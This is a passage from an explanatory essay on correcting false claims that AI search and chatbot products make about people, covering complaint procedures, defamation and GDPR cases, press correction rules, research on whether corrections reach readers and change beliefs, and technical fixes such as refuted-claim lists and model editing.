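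If the patient does tell her, Berg can repeat the search. If the same text appears, she can click the thumbs-down icon below it, choose a category and describe the problem, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Google receives her search query and the results along with her comments, so its staff can see roughly what she saw. But Google presents this feedback as a way to improve the feature for everyone and does not promise her a reply.

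The more formal route is a legal complaint, which Google's *Report Content for Legal Reasons* explains. Berg selects the product and the legal reason, and gives the content's specific web address. That requirement suits a web page much better than an Overview, which has no permanent address. She then receives a confirmation email with a reference number. Google says it will "endeavor to respond to valid notices", but sets no deadline.

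If Gemini, Google's chatbot, makes the same claim, Berg has to file a separate report. She can do this from a menu below the response, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) adds that people covered by certain privacy laws may have the right to ask Google to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses.

OpenAI accepts requests from people without a ChatGPT account. In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, it asks them for links to the relevant chats, detailed reasons, proof of identity and a contact email. Berg will have trouble providing the links if the chat belongs to her patient. OpenAI assesses accuracy from what the complainant sends and says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". An editor who received the same complaint would at least ask the reporter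 where the claim came from.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees that it will correct even a plainly false claim. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) makes corrections subject to the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". Anthropic promises a "reasonable effort" but warns that a correction may be impossible because its models are complex, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies.

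OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) does not separate complaints about ChatGPT's answers from requests to change account details, such as a misspelled name. In 2024 the company received 76,626 correction requests worldwide, completed 98.6% of them at least in part, and responded in less than 72 hours on average. Account changes may make up nearly all of these requests, so the figures cannot be compared with the four corrections in Maier's study.

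Google replied to the Munich publishers and the Aachen doctor, but both disputes ended in court. Looking only at court cases makes complaints seem to fail more often than they do, because someone whose complaint succeeds has no reason to go to court. Still, neither Google nor OpenAI promises on these pages to publish a notice or contact anyone who read the false claim, so even a successful complaint may lead only to an edit that readers aren't told about.

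### Keene v. Google

James Keene says that Google apologised three times for false claims about him and then kept publishing them. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked as a prison informant, gathering evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene later had his conviction expunged, and his memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

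Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole, in one version for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that two of these Overviews came up in a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth" and that relatives and friends saw them. Both Overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claims. Another Overview placed Keene in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall is serving a life sentence in a federal prison. The software probably attached Hall's sentence to Keene, which would make this another case of mistaken identity.

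Keene says Google responded to each of the three complaints by apologising and blaming an error by its AI. On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed the claims about the life sentence to go forward. The court had to assume at this stage that Keene's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Google displayed.

Durkin rejected some of Google's legal arguments. Google pointed to *Walters*, in which a journalist had received several warnings that ChatGPT might be wrong. Durkin found that an ordinary Google search is very different, because the person searching wants facts and has no reason to doubt a summary that cites its sources. Google also relied on its warning that Overviews may include mistakes. Keene's lawyers say their test searches produced no such warning, and the court left that dispute for later.

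Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The amended complaint alleges that an Overview again stated that he was serving life in Butner on June 15, 2026, about a year after the last of his original complaints. Later Overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, and no court has tested these allegations.

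If the allegations are true, Google repeated an old error in the Butner claim and made new ones in the claims about guns and kingpins. Recurrence is a known weakness of text that software writes afresh for each reader. But Google could still have published the new claims even if it had blocked every mention of a life sentence. A complaint about one sentence should therefore prompt the company to check what else its product publishes about that person, as an editor who finds one invented quotation checks the others.

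The complaints also matter legally. Keene is a limited public figure, someone well known in connection with a particular matter, so he has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, discussed a similar allegation in Robby Starbuck's suit against Google and suggested that continuing to publish false statements after executives and lawyers knew about them might be enough to prove actual malice.

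If a complaint proves that a company knew a claim was false, the company has some reason to make complaining difficult, or to send complaints to people who never read them. A court might treat that as recklessness, but a company could take that risk. Retraction statutes have the advantage of rewarding a publisher for acting on what it learns.

### The European right to a correction

People in Europe have another option, which doesn't require them to prove malice or financial loss. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also applies in Norway. Three of its articles are relevant:

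- Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay.
- Article 16 gives people the right to have a company rectify inaccurate data about them. The company normally has a month to respond.
- Article 19 requires the company to tell each recipient of the data about the change, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

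Article 19 is the closest thing in the law to a correction notice. It fits an ordinary database well, since a credit agency that has told three banks about a nonexistent debt must tell all three that it was wrong. If ChatGPT's users also count as recipients, OpenAI might have to notify everyone who received a false claim about Berg. It could often do this, because it keeps conversations saved in an account until the user deletes them. No regulator or court appears to have decided the question.

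Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who has no public role and has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. The reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the invented crime more believable. According to noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. The group took the case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025.

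noyb argued that OpenAI had violated Article 5. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model, which means training it further so that its answers about Holmen are accurate. noyb also wanted OpenAI to restrict its use of Holmen's data and notify everyone who had received the output. It suggested a fine as well, and fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

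OpenAI may say that it cannot do what noyb wants. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that when noyb complained about a wrong date of birth in 2024, OpenAI answered that it could block certain prompts but not correct the data. Blocking would stop ChatGPT from repeating an accusation of murder, but it would be a poor remedy for someone with an ordinary public profile, such as Berg, whose patients could no longer look her up with ChatGPT.

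ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the story about Holmen. noyb attributes this to web search, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT after Holmen asked his question. But OpenAI had not corrected the original conversation, which was still available through its link when noyb filed the complaint.

Regulators have been slow to resolve the complaint, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after it was filed. The Irish Data Protection Commission now leads the case, and noyb's log shows no update since June 2025. The commission has also become busier, with people contacting it 45% more often in 2025 than in 2024. Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* links the rise largely to people using chatbots to write their complaints.

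The Aachen doctor, by contrast, got a court order 27 days after first writing to Google. A European with a lawyer and an urgent case is probably better off going to court. A complaint to a regulator is free, but so far it has been much too slow to save a job or a concert booking.

### Requests to remove true facts

Someone who really has a fraud conviction has at least as much reason to complain as Anna Berg. A company that removed every claim people objected to would soon be hiding true information about dishonest bookkeepers and corrupt politicians. There is clearly demand for removing unflattering material. Search Engine Journal's *How to Remove Negative Content From Google Before AI Answers Cite It* gives advice on how to do it, and warns that legal action is slow and expensive when the material is true. Some people have even sent Google forged court orders.

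OpenAI's request form makes some of these problems more likely because it treats false claims and unwelcome true ones together. People can ask for the removal of information that is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate". OpenAI then weighs factors such as the person's role in public life, the age of the information, the outcome of any criminal case and the public interest. These factors are sensible for an old shoplifting conviction, and editors weigh similar ones when someone asks them to unpublish a story, but they should not apply when a claim is false. The public has no interest in reading the false claim that Holmen killed his children, whatever his role in public life.

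It would be better for the company to deal with errors first and separately, and to base the evidence it requires on what it finds when it checks the claim.

| What the company finds | What the complainant should have to provide | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| No source supports the claim | Nothing more | Remove the claim and publish a correction |
| The source is about someone else | A detail that distinguishes the two people, such as a home town | Remove the claim and publish a correction |
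| The source supports the claim, but the subject disputes it | A court record, or a correction by the original publisher | Correct the claim if the evidence is genuine; otherwise keep it and add the denial |
| The claim is true, but old or private | Reasons for removing it | Weigh the person's privacy against the public interest |

Under this approach Holmen would not have to prove his innocence. Few people could produce a document showing that a murder never happened, but a company that accuses someone of murder should be able to point to its evidence. OpenAI's reluctance to investigate is understandable when two newspapers disagree about what a minister knew. But its software can search the web, and a search would quickly have shown that the story about Holmen had no source.

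The company should also check any court document with the court named on it, since a forged order can look convincing. Requiring proof of identity prevents a rival from having true information about someone removed, but it is unnecessary for a claim with no source, which is false regardless of who reports it. A company could accept reports of errors from anyone, as newspapers do, and ask for identification only when someone wants a true claim removed.

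It is harder to decide what to do with the claim during the review. A dentist may lose patients for weeks if the company leaves a false claim up, but if the company takes claims down whenever someone complains, a candidate could suppress a true report of bribery until after an election. A reasonable compromise would be to do the quick check for a source on the day the complaint arrives and withhold the claim immediately if the check finds nothing. If a reliable source supports the claim, the company could leave it up and add that the subject disputes it.

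A company of OpenAI's size could afford to have people review complaints even at this scale, though it would be a real expense. Suppose ChatGPT produces 2,500 false and damaging claims a day, the invented rate of one per million prompts, and people complain about one in nine, as in Maier's study. That would be about 280 valid complaints a day. If each took an hour, 35 reviewers could handle them. If nine out of ten complaints were unfounded, the company would need about 350 reviewers.

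Reviewers will still make mistakes, either by refusing a valid complaint or by removing a true claim. Complainants can challenge a refusal. OpenAI tells complainants that they can go to their data protection authority, though a body like IPSO, with power to order a correction, would probably be faster. Wrongful removals are harder to notice, because nobody complains when a true claim disappears from an AI summary. When a company removes a claim that came from a newspaper article, it could tell the newspaper. The editor could then object, and might have the court record that the complainant left out.

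## Whether corrections reach the people who saw the error, and whether they work

A published correction works only if the people who read the false claim see the correction and believe it. Newsrooms have detailed rules for making corrections visible, but hardly anyone has measured whether those readers see them. The evidence on whether people believe corrections is better, and it suggests that a publisher's own retraction changes the minds of most people who believed the false claim but somewhat damages the publisher's reputation.

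### The due prominence rule

The code enforced by IPSO, the British press regulator, requires corrections to appear with *due prominence* (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026). A correction must be visible enough for the error it corrects, but not necessarily as visible as the error. In judging this, IPSO considers how serious the error was, where it appeared, what consequences it had and what the publisher has already done about it (IPSO, *Due prominence in printed media*, 2022).

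Woman's Own, a British magazine, ran a cover headline about the "DIVA demands" of the television presenter Denise Welch. The magazine accepted that it had not taken enough care over the story and offered an apology on page 3. IPSO thought this was too far back, because the claims had filled much of the cover. It told the magazine to mention the apology on the cover, in type as large as the original sub-headline.

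IPSO rarely requires a full correction on a front page. When the newspaper Metro wrongly reported on its front page that more people were dying of illnesses at home during the Covid-19 pandemic, IPSO told it to print the ruling on page two, with a pointer on the front page.

A newspaper has more freedom over where it prints corrections if it runs a corrections column in a fixed place. The Press and Journal, a Scottish daily, made an error on page three and offered to correct it on page five or six, where its corrections usually went. IPSO decided that this was not an established column because its location varied, and required the correction to appear on page three or earlier. The Press Complaints Commission, which regulated most British newspapers before IPSO, accepted the Daily Mail's new page-two column as prominent enough for two front-page errors. The fact-checking organisation Full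 Fact had objected, according to Journalism.co.uk's *PCC*. The Press Council of South Africa's *Guidance note on publication of apologies and corrections* (2021) also lets editors correct a front-page error on page two or three.

IPSO is reluctant to require corrections on front pages because newspapers use those pages to attract new readers. For the same reason, a correction on page two won't reach someone who reads a false headline in a shop and doesn't buy the paper.

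IPSO generally expects an online correction to run on the platform where the error appeared, so a false Instagram Story needs a corrective Story. For an error in a headline, it may require a separate correction linked from the homepage, according to IPSO's *Due Prominence in Digital Media*. If the error was only in the body of an article and the publisher has fixed it, a footnote may be enough. A footnote corrects the record, but few people who have already read the article will return and see it.

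### How little anyone has measured

Press codes regulate where a correction goes because editors can control that. Researchers have mostly measured placement too. For a study commissioned by IPSO, a University of Sheffield team examined 281 corrections from 2011 and 564 from 2016 in 17 British newspapers. The median time to correct an error fell from six days to three. IPSO (2024) reported that in papers with a page-two corrections column, 90% of the 2016 corrections appeared further forward than the original article. This is real progress, but the study didn't measure how many people who read an error later bought the issue that corrected it.

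*Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019), a review by the News Co/Lab, a journalism project at Arizona State University, scanned more than 50 articles. It found little research on corrections and relied heavily on research on fact-checking. The review asserted that corrected stories "never achieve the reach of the original story", but given how little research it found, that claim is probably best read as newsroom experience.

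One study of individual readers found no case in which someone read a particular falsehood and then read the fact-check of it, according to Poynter (2018). Poynter noted that these readers could have seen the falsehood debunked elsewhere. Fact-checking sites also have a harder time reaching readers than a newspaper correcting itself, because they have no existing connection with the people who read the false story.

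In December 2020, the New York Times retracted key parts of *Caliphate*, its podcast about the Islamic State group (ISIS), after doubts emerged about the main source. In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) surveyed 253 Americans about recent retractions, and only six could pick out both the Times and the topic from lists. The result shows that most people can miss even a famous newspaper's retraction of a prominent series, but it doesn't measure the retraction's reach among listeners, because most of the 253 had presumably never heard the podcast.

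Measurements of the damage an error does are also rare. In June 2025 the Daily Mail published an article about the cost of electric vehicle subsidies, and the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a think tank, complained. IPSO declined to investigate until the think tank commissioned polling which suggested that the article had misled nearly two-thirds of readers, according to Byline Times' *Daily Mail Forced to Correct Electric Car Price Claim After Misleading Readers* (2026). The think tank had an interest in a high figure, but the method is good. Asking the same questions again after the correction would have shown whether it worked.

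### The NBC New York helicopter

Audiences are easier to count on social media. In November 2011 NBC New York tweeted that police had ordered its helicopter away from the Occupy Wall Street protests. The police department denied this on Twitter, and NBC's accounts tweeted corrections. Gilad Lotan, an executive at the social media company SocialFlow, charted the traffic and found that the corrections reached fewer people than the error. Silverman (2012) presented the chart as an example of a "Law of Incorrect Tweets", under which people retweet a false report more than its correction.

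Lotan was more cautious, having seen it "go either way". Sensational stories tend to spread, and news of a mistake can itself be sensational. Ashley MacIsaac's case may be an example. Canada's national media covered the false AI Overview, so far more people probably read that it was wrong than saw it.

Even then, comparing the sizes of the two audiences doesn't give the correction's reach, because they may be different people. Suppose 10,000 people see a false claim that Anna Berg, the invented Leeds dentist, is a fraudster. A correction then gets 50,000 readers, of whom 1,000 saw the original claim. The correction's audience is five times as large as the error's, but it reached only 10% of the people who saw the error. The other 49,000 readers learn about the fraud accusation from the correction.

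### What Community Notes can tell us

The best numbers come from Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach explanations to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly once enough contributors rate it helpful, including people who have tended to disagree with each other.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, studied 40,078 posts for which users had proposed notes. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. To estimate what would have happened to these posts without a note, the researchers compared them with similar posts that never got one.

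| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The second column is much smaller because most of the activity had already happened. The figures for views allow a rough estimate of how much:

1. On average, a note prevented 159,592 views of a post.
2. That was 13.5% of the views the post would otherwise have received from then on, which implies about 1.18 million later views (159,592 ÷ 0.135).
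3. Without a note, the average post would have had about 2.89 million views in total. So about 1.71 million of them, or 59%, came before the note.

The same reasoning puts about 75% of reposts before the note, since 11.6 is only a quarter of 46.1.

These shares come from averages, which a few very popular posts can dominate, so they may not describe a typical post. They also count views rather than people. Some early viewers will have seen the post again with its note attached, though nobody knows how many. But anyone who scrolled past the post on the first day and never returned to it would have missed the note.

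A note also differs from a publisher's correction because other users write it, and the poster may disagree with it entirely. It should do better than a newspaper correction in one respect, since it appears directly below the false claim.

Speed is the main problem. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that notes appear an average of 65.7 hours after the post. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* gives a median of more than 15 hours. The figures may differ because the studies used different samples, but some notes taking many days could also pull the average well above the median. ISD found that posts get most of their views in the first few hours. In its sample of popular false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024, only 10% ever received a visible note.

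*Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, a larger study of 237,180 posts with notes, found an even larger reduction in reposts after a note, at 61.2%. It too reported that notes may come too late for the stage when a post spreads fastest. Slaughter and colleagues found that late notes were followed by more views than expected.

By this standard, the British newspapers' three days would be far too slow for an error on social media. Publishers correcting themselves should be able to act much faster than X's volunteers, though, because an editor or an AI company that has found its own mistake doesn't need agreement from people with opposing politics. X requires that agreement for its notes, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that only 11.5% of them reach it.

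### Correx: following an error to the people who shared it

Silverman advised journalists to contact everyone who had retweeted an error and ask them to pass on the correction. The News Co/Lab later built software to help with this. Its *Introducing the Correx tool* (2020) explains that Correx let an editor see who had shared a story on Twitter, post a correction or update, and reply to those people in the hope that they would share it too.

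The Kansas City Star was the first newsroom to try Correx. In June 2020 an editor looked up who had shared a story about rising Covid-19 cases, posted an update and replied to some of the sharers with large followings. One of them thanked the paper for its "outstanding journalism". The Uruguayan newspaper El País used Correx to correct a story about customs rules for online purchases from abroad, and reported that people who did not usually like the paper were surprised and praised it.

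These stories are encouraging, but they don't show how many people reshared a correction or how many of their followers saw it. Three years later, in Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023), Dan Gillmor, a cofounder of the News Co/Lab, still described the benefit as something the team hoped for.

Other research gives some reason to doubt that correcting people directly works. *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* cites a study in which Twitter users ignored 73% of the corrections they received from other users. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which people reposted lower-quality, more partisan and more toxic material after being corrected for sharing false political news.

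But being told by a stranger that you have spread a political falsehood is unpleasant. When the Kansas City Star messages people who shared a story to say that it made a mistake, it takes the blame, and they have little to be defensive about. Correx is therefore more promising than it looks from the 73%. An AI company that keeps records of its users' conversations could also contact readers who never shared anything.

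### What a retraction does to belief

Freitag and colleagues, who surveyed people about *Caliphate*, also ran the best experiment on what happens when a correction reaches someone. They recruited 2,862 Americans online and showed them an imitation Twitter feed. One tweet, attributed to the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC), was about a man who had left Toronto to become an ISIS executioner. The researchers chose the CBC because Americans were less likely to have strong feelings about it than about the Times.

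Participants then saw a second feed. A randomly chosen group saw a tweet in which the CBC retracted the story and admitted that its reporting "fell short of our standards". Another group saw a tweet from someone else asking why news organisations had relied on such a source. Two more groups saw both tweets, in different orders, and a control group saw neither.

In the control group, 63.3% rated the claim that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner as somewhat or very accurate, compared with 53.2% of those who saw the outsider's doubts and 19.0% of those who saw the CBC's own retraction.

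Part of this difference comes from the wording. The CBC admitted that its story was unreliable, while the outsider only asked pointed questions. Freitag and colleagues chose questions because outsiders can rarely prove a story false, but a flat statement that the story was wrong might have worked better. Surprisingly, people who saw both messages corrected their beliefs less than people who saw only the retraction. The researchers suggest that the outsider's tweet diluted the retraction or confused readers.

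We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much reach matters. The estimates below show what belief across the whole audience would have been if the retraction had reached only some of the people who saw the false tweet.

| Share of the audience that sees the retraction | Share of the audience that believes the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 63.3% |
| 10% | 58.9% |
| 25% | 52.2% |
| 50% | 41.2% |
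| Everyone | 19.0% |

A retraction that reached about 23% of the audience would do as much good as an outsider's doubts would if they reached everyone. A retraction that reached 10% would have almost no effect, however well written.

Real corrections probably persuade fewer of the people who see them than in the study, because the participants were told to pay close attention to the tweets and answered questions about them straight afterwards. The story was also about a stranger in another country, and Freitag and colleagues caution that a different topic or a better-known outlet might change the result.

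### Beliefs that outlast a correction

Even under these favourable conditions, nearly a fifth of the people who saw the CBC's retraction still believed the claim. Some may have missed the second tweet. Others may show what psychologists call *belief persistence*. *Do you trust experts on Twitter?* (2021) describes this as false information that, once accepted, stays in memory and keeps affecting people's judgments.

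An error can subtly affect people even after they accept the correction. One of Anna Berg's patients might read the correction, accept that the fraudster was another woman, and still choose a different dentist six months later out of vague unease. A survey question about whether Berg had committed fraud would count this patient as successfully corrected, even though Berg had lost the appointment.

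A correction can also convince each reader and still fail to change what people do. In March 2020 a rumour spread on Twitter in Japan that paper products were running out because of the pandemic. The denials spread more widely than the rumour, but people went on buying too much toilet paper. *Corrective Information Does Not Necessarily Curb Social Disruption* (2021) modelled the episode and estimated that sales would have been lowest if nobody had retweeted the denials. That estimate kept the spread of the rumour fixed, but the researchers expected that the rumour would have spread further without the denials.

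A likely explanation is that shoppers who knew there was no shortage worried that other shoppers didn't. People who deal with the subject of a false claim can be in the same position. A concert promoter might be certain that MacIsaac had no convictions and still cancel his show for fear of what ticket buyers had heard. A private message to the promoter wouldn't solve that, but a public notice the promoter could show to ticket buyers might.

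Corrections rarely make things worse. The News Co/Lab warned in a 2019 review that a correction could sometimes strengthen political partisans' false beliefs, but Freitag and colleagues cite more recent work finding that such backfire effects are extremely rare. The News Co/Lab also recommended giving readers a convincing alternative explanation and repeating the falsehood as little as possible. Both are easy to do in a case of mistaken identity like Berg's.

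People also believe corrections that are wrong. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports three experiments with more than 6,600 people in the UK, Italy and Germany. Corrections from ordinary users reduced belief in false news posts, but also in true posts that the corrections wrongly labelled as false. If a politician persuaded an AI company to "correct" an accurate report of bribery, many readers would probably stop believing the report. Before publishing a correction, a company should therefore check the evidence as carefully as it would for an accusation.

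### The cost to the publisher's reputation

Readers tend to say they like corrections. In a 1998 survey by the American Society of News Editors, more than 60% said seeing corrections made them feel better about the quality of news coverage, according to Gateway Journalism Review's *Mistakes happen, but how do we tell the readers?* Gillmor had also long expected corrections to build trust.

In the experiment, the retraction instead lowered participants' average trust in the CBC by 0.11 points on a four-point scale, equivalent to about one person in nine moving down one point. The loss was small compared with the gain in accurate beliefs, which was 0.86 points on a similar scale. It was largest among people who trusted the media most to begin with.

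Nyhan, who led the research, drew a reassuring conclusion in Nieman Lab that the experiment's figures only partly support. Nyhan argued that if a news organisation stays silent, someone else will point out the error, and "you're going to take the hit anyway".

| What the outlet did | Who else questioned the story | Change in accurate beliefs | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent | Nobody | None | None |
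| Stayed silent | An outsider | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retracted | Nobody | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Retracted | An outsider | +0.57 to +0.68 | −0.14 to −0.17 |

When an outsider questions a story, the outlet loses trust even if it stays silent, but it loses more than twice as much if it retracts the story. The CBC kept more trust by saying nothing, whether or not anyone else had noticed the error.

The best argument for owning up to an error is how readers react when they find out that a publisher hid one, but the experiment didn't test this. The outsider in the experiment criticised the CBC's choice of source and did not accuse it of a cover-up. The experiment also tested only one retraction at one moment, so it can't show whether a long record of honest corrections earns trust. Gillmor still hopes it does, but says research is needed.

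Until someone shows that honesty benefits those who practise it, the pressure to be honest has to come from elsewhere. Public embarrassment has some effect. According to the University of Rochester, users on X were 32% more likely to delete a misleading post when its Community Note was public than when it was private. But embarrassment doesn't seem to make people more careful. Chuai and colleagues followed 19,854 accounts on X and found no overall fall in misleading posts after a public note. The accounts that had been most misleading beforehand went on to post about 10% more.

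Courts can go further and make a company pay to publicize a correction widely. In 2006 an American judge ordered tobacco companies to correct decades of deception about smoking through advertisements on television and in major newspapers, as *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* recounts. The first advertisements appeared in November 2017, after years of appeals. A delay that long would not help a dentist who is losing patients this month.

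### Would AI companies face the same dilemma?

Freitag and colleagues tested a broadcaster, so applying their results to Google or OpenAI involves some guesswork. The gain in accurate beliefs would probably carry over, because people have good reason to believe an organisation that admits a mistake against its own interest, whether it is a search company or the CBC.

A chatbot's apology in the middle of a conversation is weak evidence that its claim was wrong, because the model may only be agreeing with the user. A correction notice would be more convincing if it made clear that the company had checked the claim and stood behind the correction.

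It is harder to predict how much trust AI companies would lose by issuing corrections. They could lose more than newsrooms do, since the CBC lost the most trust among people who trusted the media most, and most people who use AI for news trust the answers. They could also lose less, because users have already seen warnings that AI makes mistakes and may not be surprised by another one. Some loss of trust might be healthy, for example if a person learns that an AI Overview confused two dentists and opens the sources next time. But it hurts the company, particularly if the person switches to a competitor that makes just as many mistakes and never discloses them.

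Some recent research on corrections has studied notes that AI writes about other people's posts. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed seven months of AI-written notes on X. Each successful AI-written note took 304 user ratings, compared with 908 for a human-written one. The median time to a verdict was only slightly shorter for AI notes, at 6.0 hours against 6.3. AI could therefore make corrections much less work to draft, but we can infer little from this about whether a company would want to publish corrections of its own product, or how users would react if it did.

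A version of the CBC experiment could test that reaction. Participants would see a false AI summary about someone, followed by a correction from the company, a news report about the error, both or neither. The researchers could also ask about trust in competing products, and question everyone again a month later. If corrections send users to rivals, a company that publishes them voluntarily will be at a disadvantage, which would strengthen the case for requiring every company to publish them.

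## Correcting a text that is written anew for each reader

A newspaper can correct an online article by editing one page and adding a notice. An AI company that confirms an error has no single page to edit, so it has to stop its software from writing the false claim again, in any wording, and separately find the people who have already read it. How hard it is to stop the claim depends on where it came from.

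### Five places a false claim can come from

In an invented example, Thomas Reed, a chemistry teacher in York, has the same name as a builder in Derby who was convicted of assault in 2021. A parent looks up the teacher, and an AI search product replies, "Thomas Reed, a chemistry teacher in York, was convicted of assault in 2021."

| Where the claim comes from | Fix | How fast the fix acts | Why the claim may return |
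|---|---|---|---|
| A news page confused the two men | The publisher corrects the page | A day or more, once the search company fetches the page again | Other sites copied the error |
| The search index holds an old copy of a page that is now right | The search company replaces its copy | A few days | The same article is also at another address |
| The company stored the summary and shows it again | The company deletes the stored text | At once | The software writes it again from the same pages |
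| The software matched the builder's court report to the teacher | The company records that they are two people | As soon as the record is in use | A new article or a different search produces a new match |
| The model learned the claim in training | The product looks up the facts, or the company changes the model | Hours for a lookup, longer for a change to the model | Someone asks in other words, or a new model learns from the same text |

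The times for the last three are estimates, as companies publish little about them.

Staff can often find the source of the error by looking at the pages the software retrieved for the answer. If a live page calls the teacher a convict, the publisher made the mistake. If the live page is right and the retrieved copy is wrong, the index is out of date. If every page is accurate and it was the builder who was convicted, the software confused the two men. If no page mentions a conviction, the model probably supplied it, and staff can check by asking the question again with web search turned off. The company must have kept a record of the pages for this to work, because the same search may retrieve different ones the next day.

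### Refreshing the sources

When the original publisher corrects a page, the correction can reach an AI summary without any special effort by the AI company. Google says its AI Overviews retrieve pages from its ordinary search index, and it advises site owners to check their pages for errors and keep them up to date.

New text can reach AI answers quickly. In January 2026 Lily Ray, a search specialist, published a blog post about a Google update that never happened, saying Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Ray recounts in Search Engine Journal that AI Overviews was repeating the story within 24 hours, although Ray's blog was the only source for it. A corrected page might reach AI answers just as fast, but Google may revisit an old local news story much less often than an active blog. Ray eventually deleted the post because other sites had started to cover the story.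 Their pages would have needed correcting too.

If the newspaper has fixed its story and Google still shows the old text, Reed can ask for an update himself with Google's *Refresh Outdated Content* tool, which is for people who do not own the page. He enters the page's address and one or two words that appeared in the search result but are no longer on the page. Google can take a few days to process the request. If it approves the request, it removes the old extract until its software next visits the page.

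The tool has several limits. Reed has to file a separate request for each web address where the article appears, and an approved request expires after 180 days. Google rejects requests about information that is still on the live page, so the tool can't help if a newspaper refuses to correct its story. The tool's instructions cover search results but do not mention AI Overviews.

AI Overviews have sometimes been slower to change than search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overview Index Serving Delayed Compared To Web Results* described pages that were missing from the search results but still appeared in an Overview. Search Engine Roundtable later reported that Glenn Gabe, who monitors changes in Google Search, had checked a site that Google had just removed and found it gone from both. Gabe thinks the delay has ended, though his check covered only one site.

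Refreshing doesn't help when the software has confused two people, because the York school's website and the Derby court report are both correct. The company needs its own record that the teacher and the builder are different men, and the software should check that record whenever it retrieves a page about a Thomas Reed. The record also has to cover future pages, because the software could repeat the mistake when new articles appear, for example if the builder appeals against his conviction next year.

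### A list of refuted claims

A company can also keep a list of claims that it has confirmed to be false, and check each draft answer against the list before showing it. Reed's entry might contain:

- details that identify him, such as his job and town
- the false claim in general terms ("has a criminal conviction")
- the evidence against it, and the date when a reviewer confirmed the error
- the person the claim is really about, if the company knows.

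The software would look up each person named in a draft and use a language model to check whether the draft states or implies anything listed for that person. At 280 valid complaints a day, the rough estimate for ChatGPT given earlier, the list would grow by about 100,000 entries a year. A long list need not make the product slow, because the software would check only the entries for people named in the draft.

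The list works quickly and against all five origins, and it keeps working after a model update because it is separate from the model. The Munich injunction forbids Google to repeat particular claims about two publishers, and a list like this is the obvious way to comply.

A checker may miss a corrected claim when it is reworded. "Convicted of assault" is easy to recognise, but "Reed returned to teaching after serving his sentence" makes the same claim in different words, and "parents may want to ask the school about Reed's past" only hints at it. No published test appears to measure how many such variations a checker would catch in a working product.

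A list is therefore best combined with a repair at the source. Suppose the software drafts the false claim about Reed 100 times a month and the checker catches 95% of the drafts. Five readers a month still see the claim. If the company also separates the two men in its records, and this cuts the drafts to ten a month, one reader sees the claim about every two months. These numbers are invented, but the effects of the two repairs multiply whenever the repairs fail independently.

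Reviewers also have to get the scope of each entry right. An entry that blocked any mention of "Thomas Reed" and "assault" together would hide the builder's real conviction. One that covered only the word "assault" would let through a claim that the teacher had been in prison for robbery. Similarly, a block on James Keene's supposed life sentence would not have stopped the later claims about guns. An entry should also lapse if the facts change, since the teacher could later commit a crime. The company would also need to restrict access to the list, because it links thousands of people to false accusations.

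### Editing the model

A model can make a false claim without retrieving any page. ChatGPT stopped calling Arve Hjalmar Holmen a murderer once it could search the web, but the privacy group noyb said that the false information remained in the system, according to Dawn (2025). Noyb suspected that the training data still contained whatever had caused the error, heise online reported. The group had no access to OpenAI's models, so this is a guess, but a reasonable one. Search gives a model better material but does not remove what it learned earlier. The old claim could return if a user turns search off or if the software doesn't run a search for a question.

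*Model editing* tries to change the fact inside the model by altering some of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The best-known method, ROME, treats one part of the model as a memory in which a subject's name works like a key that retrieves facts about the subject. It slightly changes the weights so that the chosen key retrieves something else. A later method, MEMIT, spreads many such changes across several layers.

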